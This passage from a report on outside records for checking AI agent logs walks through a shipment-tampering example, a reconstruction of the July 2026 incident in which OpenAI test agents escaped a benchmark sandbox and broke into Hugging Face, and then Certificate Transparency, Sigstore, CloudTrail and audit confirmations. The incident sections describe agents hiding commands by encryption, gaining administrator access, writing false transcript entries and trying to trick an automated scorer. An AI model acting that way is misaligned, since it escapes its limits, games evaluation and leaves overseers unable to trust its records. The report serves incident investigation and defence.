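The core of the system is about 230 lines of code, excluding the rules for each log format. The proxy took about a millisecond per call. On the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the ledger needed to hold 1.08 times as much data as the logs it checked, most of it a copy of those logs. It actually took up 2.78 times their size because SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent rewrite their whole log file at every step and the researchers kept every version. Storing only the changes between versions would have reduced this to 1.95 times.

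## Comparing the records after an incident

In *Hearsay*, one research team set up both records before the first run, so a program could compare them. After a real incident, the records belong to several firms with different clocks and formats. Some delete old logs every month, and one of the firms may be at fault. Reviewers must therefore collect and authenticate the records before comparing them, and they often can't repair an early mistake.

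### Eight steps, in order

The steps assume that the sensor service signs a receipt for every answer it sends and keeps a copy.

1. Preserve the evidence. Reviewers copy the host's disk before anybody repairs or reinstalls the machine, and ask every outside writer to suspend automatic deletion. They hash each copy and lodge the digests with somebody outside the dispute, so that nobody can later accuse them of editing it.
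2. Fix the question and the decision rule before looking at the entries. In the shipment case, reviewers could ask whether the host log contains, unchanged, every answer that the service delivered to the host from 1 to 7 March. The rule specifies what would make that claim supported, contradicted or undecidable, and which differences in format to ignore. If people choose the rule afterwards, they can choose one that makes an awkward entry disappear.
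3. Obtain the records directly from each writer. An operator who forwards the service's receipts can leave some out. Reviewers should ask for the whole period plus an hour at each end, with the receipt numbers and a list of outages.
4. Verify signatures and anchors. The public keys have to come from somewhere other than the host. Reviewers also note which anchors are older than the first news of the loss. They keep a record that fails these checks, but label it as unauthenticated.
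5. Match entries by correlation identifier. Matching by position fails as soon as one entry is missing, because every later entry then lines up with the wrong receipt. A retry may reuse the identifier, so reviewers compare the nonce as well.
6. Recompute the digests. Reviewers don't rely on any digests in the host log. They put the text of both versions into canonical form and hash it themselves. If the digests differ, they compare the two versions field by field.
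7. Compare in both directions, from the host log to the receipts and from the receipts to the host log.
8. Classify each discrepancy. For each one, reviewers list the innocent and culpable explanations and look for a further record that would be different under each.

### A week of temperature readings

Suppose the spoiled medicine is discovered on 9 March. For 1 to 7 March, the host log has 1,000 answers from the sensor service, and the service has 1,003 receipts.

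| Result | Host entries | Source receipts |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 994 | 994 |
| Same identifier and nonce, different content | 2 | 2 |
| Only in the host log | 4 | 0 |
| Only at the source | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,003 |

There are 13 discrepancies, although the totals differ by only three. Reviewers who looked up each host entry among the receipts would find six of them but miss the seven unlogged answers. Reviewers who looked up each receipt among the host entries would find nine but miss the four entries that have no receipt. A report that 99.4% of host entries match would be accurate, but it would be useless if the reading that led to the release were among the other 0.6%.

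| Discrepancy | Innocent explanations | Culpable explanations | Records that could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content differs | An encoding fault; a harness bug that attached another container's reading | Someone on the host changed the value; the service changed its copy after the loss | The original bytes of the answer; both parties' anchors; the model provider's copy of the input |
| Only in the host log | The service lost its receipt; a clock error moved the entry into the period; the harness logged a stored answer as a new one | Someone added a false entry | The service's signature on the answer; its receipt numbers and outage list; the network gateway's log |
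| Only at the source | A retry, with only the last answer logged; an answer lost on the network; a clock error; a logging fault | Someone left out or deleted an unwelcome reading; the service invented a receipt | The gateway's record of delivery; the provider's copy of the input; the host's earlier anchors |

The extra hour at each end resolves three discrepancies. The host's clock ran 40 seconds fast, so it logged two answers from the last seconds of 28 February as arriving on 1 March, although their receipts fell outside the period. It also logged an answer from late on 7 March as arriving on 8 March, which left that answer's receipt without a matching log entry in the period.

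Two host entries still have no receipt. For one of them, the host has kept the service's signed answer. The signature verifies, and the service's receipt numbers skip one on an afternoon when its disk failed, so the service lost the receipt. The other entry has no signature, there is no gap in the numbers, and the gateway has no matching connection. The entry does repeat, to the second, the thermometer time of an answer from ten minutes earlier. The harness may have reused a stored answer when the service was slow. Its code confirms that it does this. (Without such a feature in the code, a false entry would be the likelier explanation.)

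Six receipts still have no host entry. Four are ordinary retries. Each shares a correlation identifier with an entry that matched another receipt, and the gateway's log shows that the connection broke each time before the answer was complete. The other two are for warm readings from container 117, 9.3 °C at 06:08 and 9.2 °C at 06:10. The gateway delivered both in full, so the host received two readings that are missing from its log.

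Two pairs differ in content. In one, the temperature is the same in both versions, but the host's version of the time has ".000" after the seconds. When reviewers run the receipt through the harness's own conversion code, they get exactly the logged text, so the difference is an encoding fault. The other pair is the 06:12 reading, which is 9.1 °C in the receipt and 4.1 °C in the log.

That explains ten of the 13. The other three all involve warm readings from one container within four minutes. Ordinary logging faults are no more likely to affect warm readings than cold ones. If 30 of the 1,003 receipts are above 8 °C, the chance that three independent faults would all affect warm readings is about (30/1,003)³, or one in 37,000. But faults aren't always independent. A power failure could warm the cargo and interrupt the container's connection at the same time. That might explain missing answers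 if the gateway hadn't delivered them, but it wouldn't change a reading of 9 °C to 4 °C.

The anchors narrow down the time of the change. The service had filed a digest of that morning's receipts with the insurer by 07:00 on the day of the release, so it recorded its 9.1 before hearing about the spoiled medicine. The host's 06:15 root, which the trucking firm holds, covers an entry of 4.1, so the false number was in the log within three minutes of the answer's arrival. Under the rule from the second step, the claim about the log is contradicted.

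To find out who or what was responsible, reviewers still need the model provider's copy of the 06:12 request. If it contains 4.1, the model received a false number and followed its rule, and reviewers should examine the harness and everyone with access to it. If it contains 9.1, the model broke its rule by ordering the release, and someone or something rewrote the log afterwards. Three minutes is little time for a staff member to do that, but plenty for a program, including the agent itself. If the provider has no copy, reviewers may be unable to determine who or what was responsible.

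### How Hugging Face reconstructed the July 2026 intrusion

Investigators of the best-documented AI incident so far had much less evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, when some of them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. At that point, it had a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

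The full reconstruction followed on 27 July in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reprints, covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. Hugging Face used two sets of records:

- the agents' own logs, from a code sandbox at another company that the agents had taken over and used as a base;
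- Hugging Face's platform logs, mainly from the machines that process datasets, from its programming interface (API), and from the containers that run its software.

While stopping the attack, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox. It mapped the logged actions to commands and benchmark submissions, then correlated them with its platform logs. Intruders don't attach correlation identifiers to their actions, so this kind of matching has to rely on details such as a command's wording, when it ran and the credentials it used.

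The attacking agents had administrator rights on the sandbox, so they could have altered its logs, as the operator of any host can. The platform logs matter because other machines produced them, although the agents also broke into some of those machines. An action that appears in both sets of logs is much better established than one known only from the sandbox. The summary gives the number of actions recovered, but not how many of them the platform logs confirm. The total also can't include actions from the sandbox logs that Hugging Face didn't retrieve.

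Hugging Face had to make the log entries readable before comparing them, because the agents had split up and encrypted many of the instructions they sent. A plain search of the logs found only 25% of the stolen secrets, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an account of the report by the security firm noze. Hugging Face recovered the rest after working out the encryption key. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked analysis of the attack code because they did not distinguish investigators from attackers. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. This also kept the evidence inside the company.

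Digests helped check whether the agents had altered the software that Hugging Face distributes, which was possible because they had gained write access to some of its source code. According to noze, the published packages and container images matched their expected digests. Reviewers can make this check without understanding what the agents did, but they need a list of expected digests that the agents couldn't change.

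### Linking two companies' records

OpenAI had dealt with an earlier compromise of the same internal server. In its incident report, OpenAI describes taking the server offline on 5 July and preserving its storage before building a replacement. After a new alert on 19 July, it reinstalled the worker machines it knew to be compromised. Hugging Face also rebuilt its affected machines. Rebuilding a machine removes an intruder but also erases any record that exists only there, so the records need to be copied first.

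The two companies connected their investigations through traces the agents had left. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files from a storage account that the agents had used at a third company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's server. Together, these matches made a single incident very likely, though any one of them could have been a coincidence. OpenAI announced its agents' role the next day, eight days after the attack ended.

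The companies' timelines disagree in places. According to noze, Hugging Face's timeline has the agents running commands with administrator rights on the outside sandbox from 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI dates the first command on what appears to be the same sandbox to 08:30, and the first confirmed administrator access to 11:34. A clock error of several hours is possible but unlikely. OpenAI may have lacked the records of the earliest commands, or the companies may be counting different events. OpenAI's table also has agents sharing a means of access to the sandbox at 03:32, which makes a first command at 04:01 plausible. The hosting company's records might resolve the discrepancy, since the agents controlled a customer's container there but not the platform underneath.

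In September, a group of outside researchers found a record that neither company had mentioned. The agents had stored pieces of code in almost a million links on a public link-shortening service. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how the group collected the links and reassembled more than 80,000 scripts and other payloads. Hugging Face hadn't known of this list of links, but said the payloads duplicated ones it already had.

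That reply is some evidence that Hugging Face's reconstruction was fairly complete, because the group started from a third party's records and found little that the company lacked, but the reply is Hugging Face's own assessment. Comparing the 80,000 payloads with the 17,600 actions doesn't reveal how much is missing, since one action could involve many payloads and a stored script may never have run.

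### Transcripts chosen by the company under review

OpenAI invited three researchers from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study its agents' behaviour. The researchers agreed the scope with OpenAI and worked on its premises for six days, but had no direct access to its systems. OpenAI chose which transcripts of agent runs they read and could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers judged that OpenAI removed nothing important without a note in the text.

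Wijk and colleagues began with about 80 transcripts and later had about 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they used a second record, a copy of the messages that the agents had left for each other on an internal OpenAI server. They picked messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages, traced a quarter of them, and estimated that the set of transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity.

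OpenAI then supplied another 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. It had selected these with a simple text search for the location of the message board. With about 1,300 transcripts in all, the researchers repeated the test on 100 random messages:

- they traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them;
- they traced six to a particular agent but not to an action;
- they couldn't trace one.

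The detailed breakdown adds up to 101, so one of its figures must be off by one. In some of the six cases, the transcript ended before the agent wrote the message. In others, the agent's container had been reset to an earlier state and part of the record was missing. One agent noted that it was seeing messages it didn't remember sending.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set wrote "well over 95%" of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. The first figure is slightly overstated if it rests on this sample alone, since one miss in 100 is compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 5%. The test was still the most useful part of the inquiry for judging its evidence, because it exposed the gaps in the earlier selection and OpenAI responded by filling most of them.

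The message board wasn't an independent record, however. The agents wrote it, and OpenAI stored and copied it. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, a week after the attack. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to machines running the message server, so they might have been able to change messages from any point in the period before OpenAI copied them. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages in a way that mattered, but they couldn't rule it out.

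### Reconstructed times

The transcripts had approximate start and end times, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the researchers that it couldn't reconstruct these within the time and computing power available. The researchers therefore looked for places where an agent had seen the real time, for instance by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. If an agent saw time t₁ at entry n₁ and time t₂ at entry n₂, the estimate for an entry n between them is

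t = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (n − n₁) / (n₂ − n₁)

If the agent saw 06:00 at entry 100 and 06:10 at entry 200, linear interpolation gives entry 150 a time of 06:05. This assumes that every entry takes equally long. If entry 120 was a command that ran for eight minutes, entry 150 came at about 06:09.

To test the method, the researchers hid a known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the two. Over about 139,000 such cases, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, and the worst error was about nine hours. But known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered stretches where the time was easy to estimate. OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 actions. Compared with these, the ten times that agents had seen were right to within a few seconds, and the ten estimates to within a few minutes.

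That is good enough to show which day a group of agents started the attack. It wouldn't settle the shipment case, which depends on whether the 9.1 °C reading arrived before or after a release order only one minute apart from it.

### OpenAI's statement about its logs

Wijk and colleagues found that some of the transcripts contained false entries. In its own report, published the same day, OpenAI states that none of the manipulation attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

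The two statements seem to conflict, but they may describe different records. OpenAI's statement covers the logs its automated graders and monitoring systems use, and only the attempts OpenAI observed. The researchers described the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read a separate record. If they read the same transcripts, OpenAI's statement is hard to reconcile with the researchers' finding. The researchers didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

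OpenAI could settle this with a small comparison. It could take one run whose transcript has a known false entry, retrieve the grader's and the monitor's logs of that run, and let an outsider compare all three. Digests of each log, stored elsewhere since July, would show that nobody had altered the logs since then.

The researchers had too much text to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the attack. They found many errors and noticed no lies, but couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. AI models also missed many of the altered logs in *Hearsay*, so a model's failure to find further tampering is only weak evidence that there was none.

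### What outside attestations could have settled

The researchers could not verify OpenAI's statement that the transcripts were unredacted, though they saw no sign of redaction. They could have checked this themselves if OpenAI had sent an outsider a digest of each transcript as it grew. A digest of the message board from 13 July would likewise have revealed any deletions made in the week before OpenAI copied it.

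An outside timestamp on each action would have replaced most of the estimated times with upper limits a few seconds or minutes after the event. It might also have explained the gap between the two companies' timelines, if the timestamps covered the outside sandbox.

Checking how the transcripts were chosen would have required a different kind of record. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and if an outsider had held a numbered list of those runs, the researchers could have asked why they were reading these 1,300 and not others. Without a list, they had to estimate from messages how much was missing. Even a complete list wouldn't have recovered the activity lost when containers were reset.

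To correct the false entries, investigators would have needed a second system that the agents could not access, recording what the agents' computers actually did. No digest would have corrected those entries.

Signed receipts from Hugging Face wouldn't have identified the attacker either. The agents used credentials that ordinary Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet, so many of the receipts would have carried those users' names. The companies made the connection from the storage account and the server's name, which no receipt scheme would have required anyone to record.

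The agents' reasons are also disputed. Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the outside researchers told Fortune the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. Attestation could prove that an agent's written reasoning is the text it produced in July, but people would still disagree about what the text means and how far it reflects why the agent acted.

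An attestation also could not settle whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests earlier. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents that were using an internal server as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A timestamp could prove when they gave that advice and what information they had, but people could still disagree about whether their judgement was sound.

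## Uses in computer security and financial audit

An intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites, altered records there much as AI agents altered records of the Hugging Face attack fifteen years later. Browser makers now require an outside record when a company vouches for a website, so there are years of evidence on how second records work at scale.

### Certificate Transparency

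When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to that web address. The signer is a certification authority (CA), one of the organisations on a list that comes with the browser or operating system. In 2011 any CA on the list could sign a certificate for any address, and the owner of the address had no reliable way to find out.

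*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins et al., 2012) describes what the security firm Fox-IT found at DigiNotar. The intruder issued the first false certificate on 10 July 2011. DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July, cancelled the false certificates it knew about, and by the end of the month thought it had contained the damage. But it had missed one that covered all of Google's subdomains. For weeks somebody used that certificate to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran.

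The intruder at DigiNotar had controlled all eight servers that issued certificates, and the logs were generally stored on those same servers. The investigators found evidence of tampering. They identified 531 false certificates but couldn't say how many more there were, because several servers held serial numbers that matched nothing in DigiNotar's official records. They could follow up on suspicious log entries, but couldn't take a lack of such entries as evidence that nothing had happened. An independent auditor had examined DigiNotar every year, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

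What the investigators lacked was a list of certificates that DigiNotar couldn't edit. Google engineers began work on one that year, and it became Certificate Transparency (CT):

1. Before issuing a certificate, the CA sends a preliminary version to at least two public logs. Each log is a Merkle tree, and several independent organisations run them.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate to its tree within a fixed time, usually 24 hours.
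3. The CA puts these promises in the certificate.
4. The browser refuses a certificate that doesn't have enough promises.
5. Monitoring services download the logs and alert the owners of web addresses to new certificates in their names.

A certificate authority can still sign a certificate in secret, but the major browsers will reject it, which does much to solve the completeness problem. The same approach would work if the trucking firm refused orders without the gateway's signature.

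In September 2025, the logs exposed twelve certificates that Fina, a Croatian CA, had issued without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public service run by the internet company Cloudflare. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports Fina's explanation that somebody had entered the wrong addresses during internal tests. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse, but Fina had issued the first certificate in February 2024, about 18 months before anyone reported the problem. Three were still valid when Zhang published the details on a mailing list in *Incident Report* (2025).

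Cloudflare should have noticed first, since it operates CT logs and alerts its customers to wrongly issued certificates. Its alerts didn't work for certificates issued to IP addresses. It also had too many domain names for its staff to review every alert by hand, and it hadn't turned alerts on for every name because there were so many irrelevant alerts. When two outsiders reported the problem privately, Cloudflare misjudged both reports.

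The discovery also depended on luck, because Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs. Most programs that use 1.1.1.1 are not browsers and don't check for promises of logging, so the certificates would still have worked in any of them that trusted Fina. Microsoft's list of trusted CAs included Fina, but Apple's, Google's and Mozilla's did not.

### When the log itself fails

A Certificate Transparency (CT) log is a second writer, and it can also fail. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 failures from 2016 to 2025, 16 of which were fatal to the log.

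| Failure | Cases | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| The log promised to add a certificate and never did | 6 | 6 |
| The log added certificates after the deadline | 5 | 0 |
| The log was unavailable for days | 5 | 3 |
| The log signed contradictory roots | 4 | 4 |
| Data loss, an inconsistent entry, or a compromised private key (one case each) | 3 | 3 |

None of the causes Ayer lists is an operator's attempt to deceive. In six cases, and probably four more, the software issued promises faster than it could add certificates to the tree.

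Outsiders do catch contradictory roots, which equivocation would also produce. Ayer (2020), in *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs*, published two inconsistent signed roots from one log, for 228,935 and 455,962 entries. Ayer's later list attributes the two failures of this kind in 2020 to an operator who had connected a test log to the real log's data.

A single wrong bit can permanently break a log built on a Merkle tree. In June 2021, Google's monitoring found that one bit had flipped in a stored digest of Yeti 2022, a log that the CA DigiCert operated. DigiCert could have repaired the log only by finding an entry that hashes to the corrupted digest, which is infeasible. Chrome therefore retired the log, as O'Brien (2021) explains in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) predicted no effect on people who use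 or run websites. Under Chrome's rules, a promise that a log issued before its retirement still counts if the certificate also has one from a log that Chrome hasn't retired.

In a worse failure, DigiCert's staff were slow to act on warnings about its logs. Google told DigiCert on 17 March 2025 that the logs were missing their deadlines, but the engineers who investigated reported no major problem. DigiCert's own software then sent alerts about its Nessie log for ten days, and nobody acted on them until 31 March, when some certificates were already missing from the tree. The disks had been too slow for the number of certificates. Blevins (2025), in *DigiCert working to address log issues*, gives alert fatigue, gaps in training and unclear ownership as the likely reasons for the delay. DigiCert lost three logs, and a fourth, Yeti 2025, had unrecoverable errors by July (Ibarra Lopez, *Retiring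 Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*, 2025).

Chrome's security engineers now take turns watching the logs and aim to respond to problems within 24 hours. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes software that checks whether each log is available, contains the certificates it should, and has a consistent tree. Someone would also have to monitor any log of AI inputs, and the sensor service in the shipment example is unlikely to take on that work.

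### Certificate logs in 2025 and 2026

The original log design had become expensive. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, was paying almost a million dollars a year for cloud services to run its logs, and each half-year of certificates took up 7 to 10 terabytes. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, announced that the logs would accept no new entries after 30 November 2025 and would shut down completely on 28 February 2026.

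Their replacements store the tree as ordinary files of 256 elements each, which are inexpensive to store and easy to copy. A new-style log also adds a certificate to its tree before it answers the CA. The CA waits slightly longer, but this prevents the log from promising to add a certificate and then failing to add it. In November 2025, Chrome still required one promise from an old-style log, and DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed dropping that rule.

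The rules for CAs are becoming stricter as well. DigiCert announced that from June 2026 it would log all its public certificates, including test certificates, and cited Chrome's policy as the reason. That policy does not directly bind Fina, which isn't on Chrome's list of trusted CAs.

Chrome next plans to make logging part of issuing a certificate. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes Merkle Tree Certificates. A CA signs one tree root for perhaps millions of certificates, and each website presents a proof that its certificate is in the tree. A CA can't issue such a certificate without putting it in a public tree. Haber and Stornetta's telephone switch, which couldn't process a call without linking it to the last one, used the same principle. Google and Cloudflare are testing the design on real traffic, with a wider introduction planned for 2027.

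### Software signing and the Rekor log

Programmers build software from packages they download from public registries. Most large registries for programming languages accept uploads from anyone with an account. A registry's signature on a package shows that the download matches the upload. But Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that the registry will also sign a package uploaded with a stolen password or token.

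Sigstore, an open-source project, records who signed what. A developer or an automated build system logs in with an existing identity, receives a short-lived certificate, and signs the package's digest. Sigstore's public log, Rekor, records the signing, and people who install the package can check an inclusion proof showing that the entry is in the log. *Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset* (Blauzvern and Martin-Jones, 2025) describes how a package's developers can search the log for signatures they didn't make. According to Sigstore, the registries PyPI and Maven Central have adopted its signed statements, and NVIDIA has used them for AI models in its catalogue since July 2025.

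A Rekor entry can be accurate even if the package it describes is malicious. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, September 2026) reports on a compromised package in the npm registry that had a valid statement of origin. Under "trusted publishing", a registry accepts releases from a project's automated build process instead of requiring a long-lived password. An attacker who takes over that process can publish malware, and the statement will correctly name the project's build system as the source. The broken thermometer presents the same problem, since the service's signature on its reading is genuine.

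Weaknesses in the login step can also compromise signing. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw that gave anyone with one stolen login token permanent signing access, even though Sigstore's certificates are supposed to be short-lived.

Sigstore's main difficulty is that few people check. *Package managers have an integrity problem* (Ryan, 2026) tested whether 25 popular package managers, the programs that download and install software packages, would detect malicious code from a compromised registry. Only two verified every package they downloaded. In *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), an interview study of Sigstore users, eight participants used Rekor, Sigstore's log, but the interviews included very little mention of monitoring it.

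Monitoring tools came late. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (December 2025) described work to ready rekor-monitor, a program that alerts package authors to unexpected signatures, for production use. Sigstore's *Rekor v2* adds witnesses, outside parties that countersign the log's root after checking that the log has only grown. Witnesses make it harder for a log operator to show different users different versions of the log, but they don't look for malicious packages.

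### Signed digests in the cloud

When a company runs its agent on rented computers, the cloud provider may be able to serve as a second writer of logs. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers CloudTrail, which records requests made in a customer's account, such as a request to start a machine or change a permission, and delivers the log files to the customer's storage. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, customers can also turn on an hourly digest file, which lists the past hour's log files with the digest of each. AWS signs every digest file with a private key that the customer doesn't have.

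The digest files are stored in the same place as the logs, so an intruder with enough rights can delete both. But the intruder can't forge replacements, and each digest file contains the signature of the previous one, so a deletion breaks the chain. AWS also delivers a signed digest file for each hour with no activity, according to its *CloudTrail digest file structure*. Reviewers can therefore distinguish an hour with no activity from one whose records were deleted, which they can't do with an ordinary log.

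An administrator can still switch the protection off. If it is off from noon on 2 January to noon on 10 January, AWS creates no digest files for the log files delivered in that period. The new chain starts with a digest file that doesn't refer to an earlier one. Reviewers can see the gap, but they can't verify any log files from it.

The command that checks the logs looks only at files listed in a digest file, so it doesn't detect a forged file that somebody has added to the storage area. It also can't check log files listed in an invalid digest file. In an example from AWS, one of 23 digest files is invalid, but the command still reports "63/63 log files valid" because the total excludes any log files listed in the invalid digest file.

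Reviewers have to trust AWS, which writes the log entries, holds the signing key and could sign a second version of the log for the same hours. The cold-storage company and its insurer could probably accept that, since AWS has no stake in their dispute, but not if an AWS product had caused the loss. A customer can reduce the risk by sending each digest file to an outside party when it arrives. There are few publicly documented cases of digest files exposing real tampering, so the argument for using them is based mostly on their design.

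### Estonia's hash calendar

The Estonian cryptographers Ahto Buldas and Märt Saarepera designed their hash calendar so that people could check a timestamp without trusting its issuer. The calendar is a Merkle tree with one leaf for every second since the start of 1970. Each second, the system combines the digests that clients have just submitted into a small tree, whose root becomes the calendar's next leaf.

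The position of a leaf gives its time. A reading stamped at 06:12:00 UTC on 4 March 2026 would be under leaf 1,772,604,720, counting from zero. The inclusion proof shows at each step whether the next digest joins from the left or the right. Reviewers who know how many leaves the tree had can use this pattern to work out the leaf's number, and so its time. Under RFC 3161, by contrast, reviewers have to trust the timestamping authority's clock.

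The operators periodically publish the calendar's top digest in newspapers such as the *Financial Times*, much as Surety has done with its hash chain. Until the next publication, users have to trust the operators.

The system built on the calendar is called Keyless Signature Infrastructure (KSI), because checking a published timestamp requires no secret key. Estonia uses it to protect records, including its health, property, business and succession registries. The calendar contains only digests, while the state keeps the records themselves. In 2017, researchers found a flaw in the chips of about 750,000 Estonian identity cards that could let an attacker compute the private keys. Such a flaw would not affect a timestamp that depends only on hash functions and a digest printed in a newspaper.

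The calendar can reveal that an official changed a land record after it was timestamped, but not that the entry was false from the start. There is no well-known case of it exposing a falsified public record, though it may have deterred some falsification.

### Asking the bank

Under ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from an independent source outside the company or when the auditor obtains it directly. To check how much money a company has, the auditor therefore writes to its bank. Under ISA 505, the bank's direct reply is an external confirmation, and the auditor must keep control of the requests.

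The fraud at the food company Parmalat shows why auditors should control how their confirmation requests are sent. Parmalat's Cayman Islands subsidiary, Bonlat, claimed to have €3.95 billion at Bank of America, and Bonlat's auditors had a confirming letter on the bank's letterhead. In December 2003, the bank stated that the account did not exist. Somebody at Parmalat had forged the letter. The auditors had reportedly sent their request through Parmalat's own mail, which gave the company a chance to answer it.

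The German payments company Wirecard claimed a false balance of €1.9 billion, supposedly held in two Philippine banks. In June 2020, both banks said that Wirecard was not their customer and that the documents showing it had accounts there were forged. In its audits of earlier years, EY had reportedly relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the Singapore bank where the money was then supposed to be.

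In both cases the true answer was available from the bank all along, and the fraud collapsed soon after the bank gave it directly. An outside source therefore provides little assurance if the company under audit controls communication with it. The auditor has to choose the source, find its address independently, send the request and receive the answer.

US regulators have had to repeat this lesson. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for audits of listed companies, replaced its old standard partly because inspections kept finding problems with confirmations. Some auditors had failed to keep control of the process, according to the Federal Register (2023). The new version, PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), applies to financial years that end on or after 15 June 2025. A notice on Justia (2023), a legal website, lists several of its changes:

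- The auditor, rather than the company, should select the items to confirm.
- The auditor may get evidence by directly accessing the outside source's records.
- Silence is weak evidence. A "negative confirmation" asks the recipient to reply only if the figure is wrong, and the auditor can now use such requests only in combination with other checks.

Many confirmations now pass through online services, and some banks respond only through a particular service. The PCAOB has warned that auditors must determine whether they can rely on the service's processes and controls, according to The Trusted Professional.

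Each of these rules also applies to a review of the spoiled shipment. If the operator supplies the sensor service's public key, its web address or the name of a helpful contact, the operator could fake the confirmation, as Parmalat did. If the trucking firm never complained about a warm container, that doesn't confirm the container was cold.

### What an AI deployment shares with these cases

Certificate Transparency has the best record of exposing errors. Certificates have a standard format, so one program can check them all. Browsers check them automatically when people visit websites. The owner of each web address has a reason to look for false certificates, and a certificate authority that doesn't log its certificates can't sell them for use in browsers.

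| Case | Who routinely checks | What happens if the record is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency | Browsers, monitoring services and Chrome's engineers | The browser refuses the certificate |
| Rekor | Some package managers and package authors | Often nothing |
| CloudTrail digest files | The customer, by running a command | The command reports a gap |
| Hash calendar | Anyone with the record and its proof | The record has no proof of its date |
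| Bank confirmation | One auditor, usually once a year | The auditor has to look for other evidence |
| Agent's temperature reading | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | The truck leaves anyway |

Some parts of an AI deployment are standard objects, such as model files, which can be signed in much the same way as software packages. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025), a design for a directory of AI agents, gives publishers the option of recording their signatures on an agent's description in a transparency log. Inputs are much more varied. An agent may read a temperature, a web page and a customs form within a minute, and no common format covers all three, though standards groups are working on general formats such as SCITT.

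The shipment agent's readings also have fewer potential checkers than a web certificate. Using a false certificate widely is risky because any recipient might report it. Only one host receives the 06:12 reading, so there is no other recipient to notice if the harness changes it. Publishing the readings would let more people check them but would also expose the customers' business. The company could instead publish cryptographic commitments to the readings, but outsiders couldn't judge the temperatures from those.

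Parties with an interest in checking, such as the insurer and the owner of the medicine, may still miss problems. Cloudflare had the motive, the expertise and the data, but missed twelve certificates. An insurer alerted to every reading would probably do no better. Alerts limited to releases with no signed reading, or with one above 8 °C, would be few enough for somebody to investigate.

The browser's refusal to accept noncompliant certificates is the hardest part to copy, because no company has as much power over the operators of AI agents as a few browser makers have over every CA that wants to do business on the web. Within a single supply chain, though, the trucking firm could refuse to move a container without a signed reading from the sensor service.

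Bank confirmations are the closest model for confidential inputs with a single source. The insurer can ask the sensor service for the 06:12 reading without needing a public log. But a bank keeps its ledger for its own purposes and expects auditors to ask about it, whereas a sensor service may delete its readings after a month. The contract should require the service to keep its readings and to answer the insurer directly, and the parties need to sign it before the first shipment.

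## Costs and weaknesses compared with logging inside the host

Contracts with a sensor service, an insurer and a trucking firm may take months to negotiate, but the operator can turn on a host log in an afternoon without asking anyone. The log is also the only record of what happens between an input's arrival and the model's use of it. The sensor service has a record of sending 9.1 and the model provider has a record of receiving 4.1, but only the host could have recorded that the harness retried a request, converted a unit or reused a stored answer in between.

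In *Hearsay*, AI models usually identified the fault from the harness's log alone, and the outside ledger didn't help them identify it. Reviewers therefore need outside records to check the host log but can't replace the log with them. An operator who wants better evidence can start by making the log harder to alter.

### Write-once storage, remote copies and changing keys

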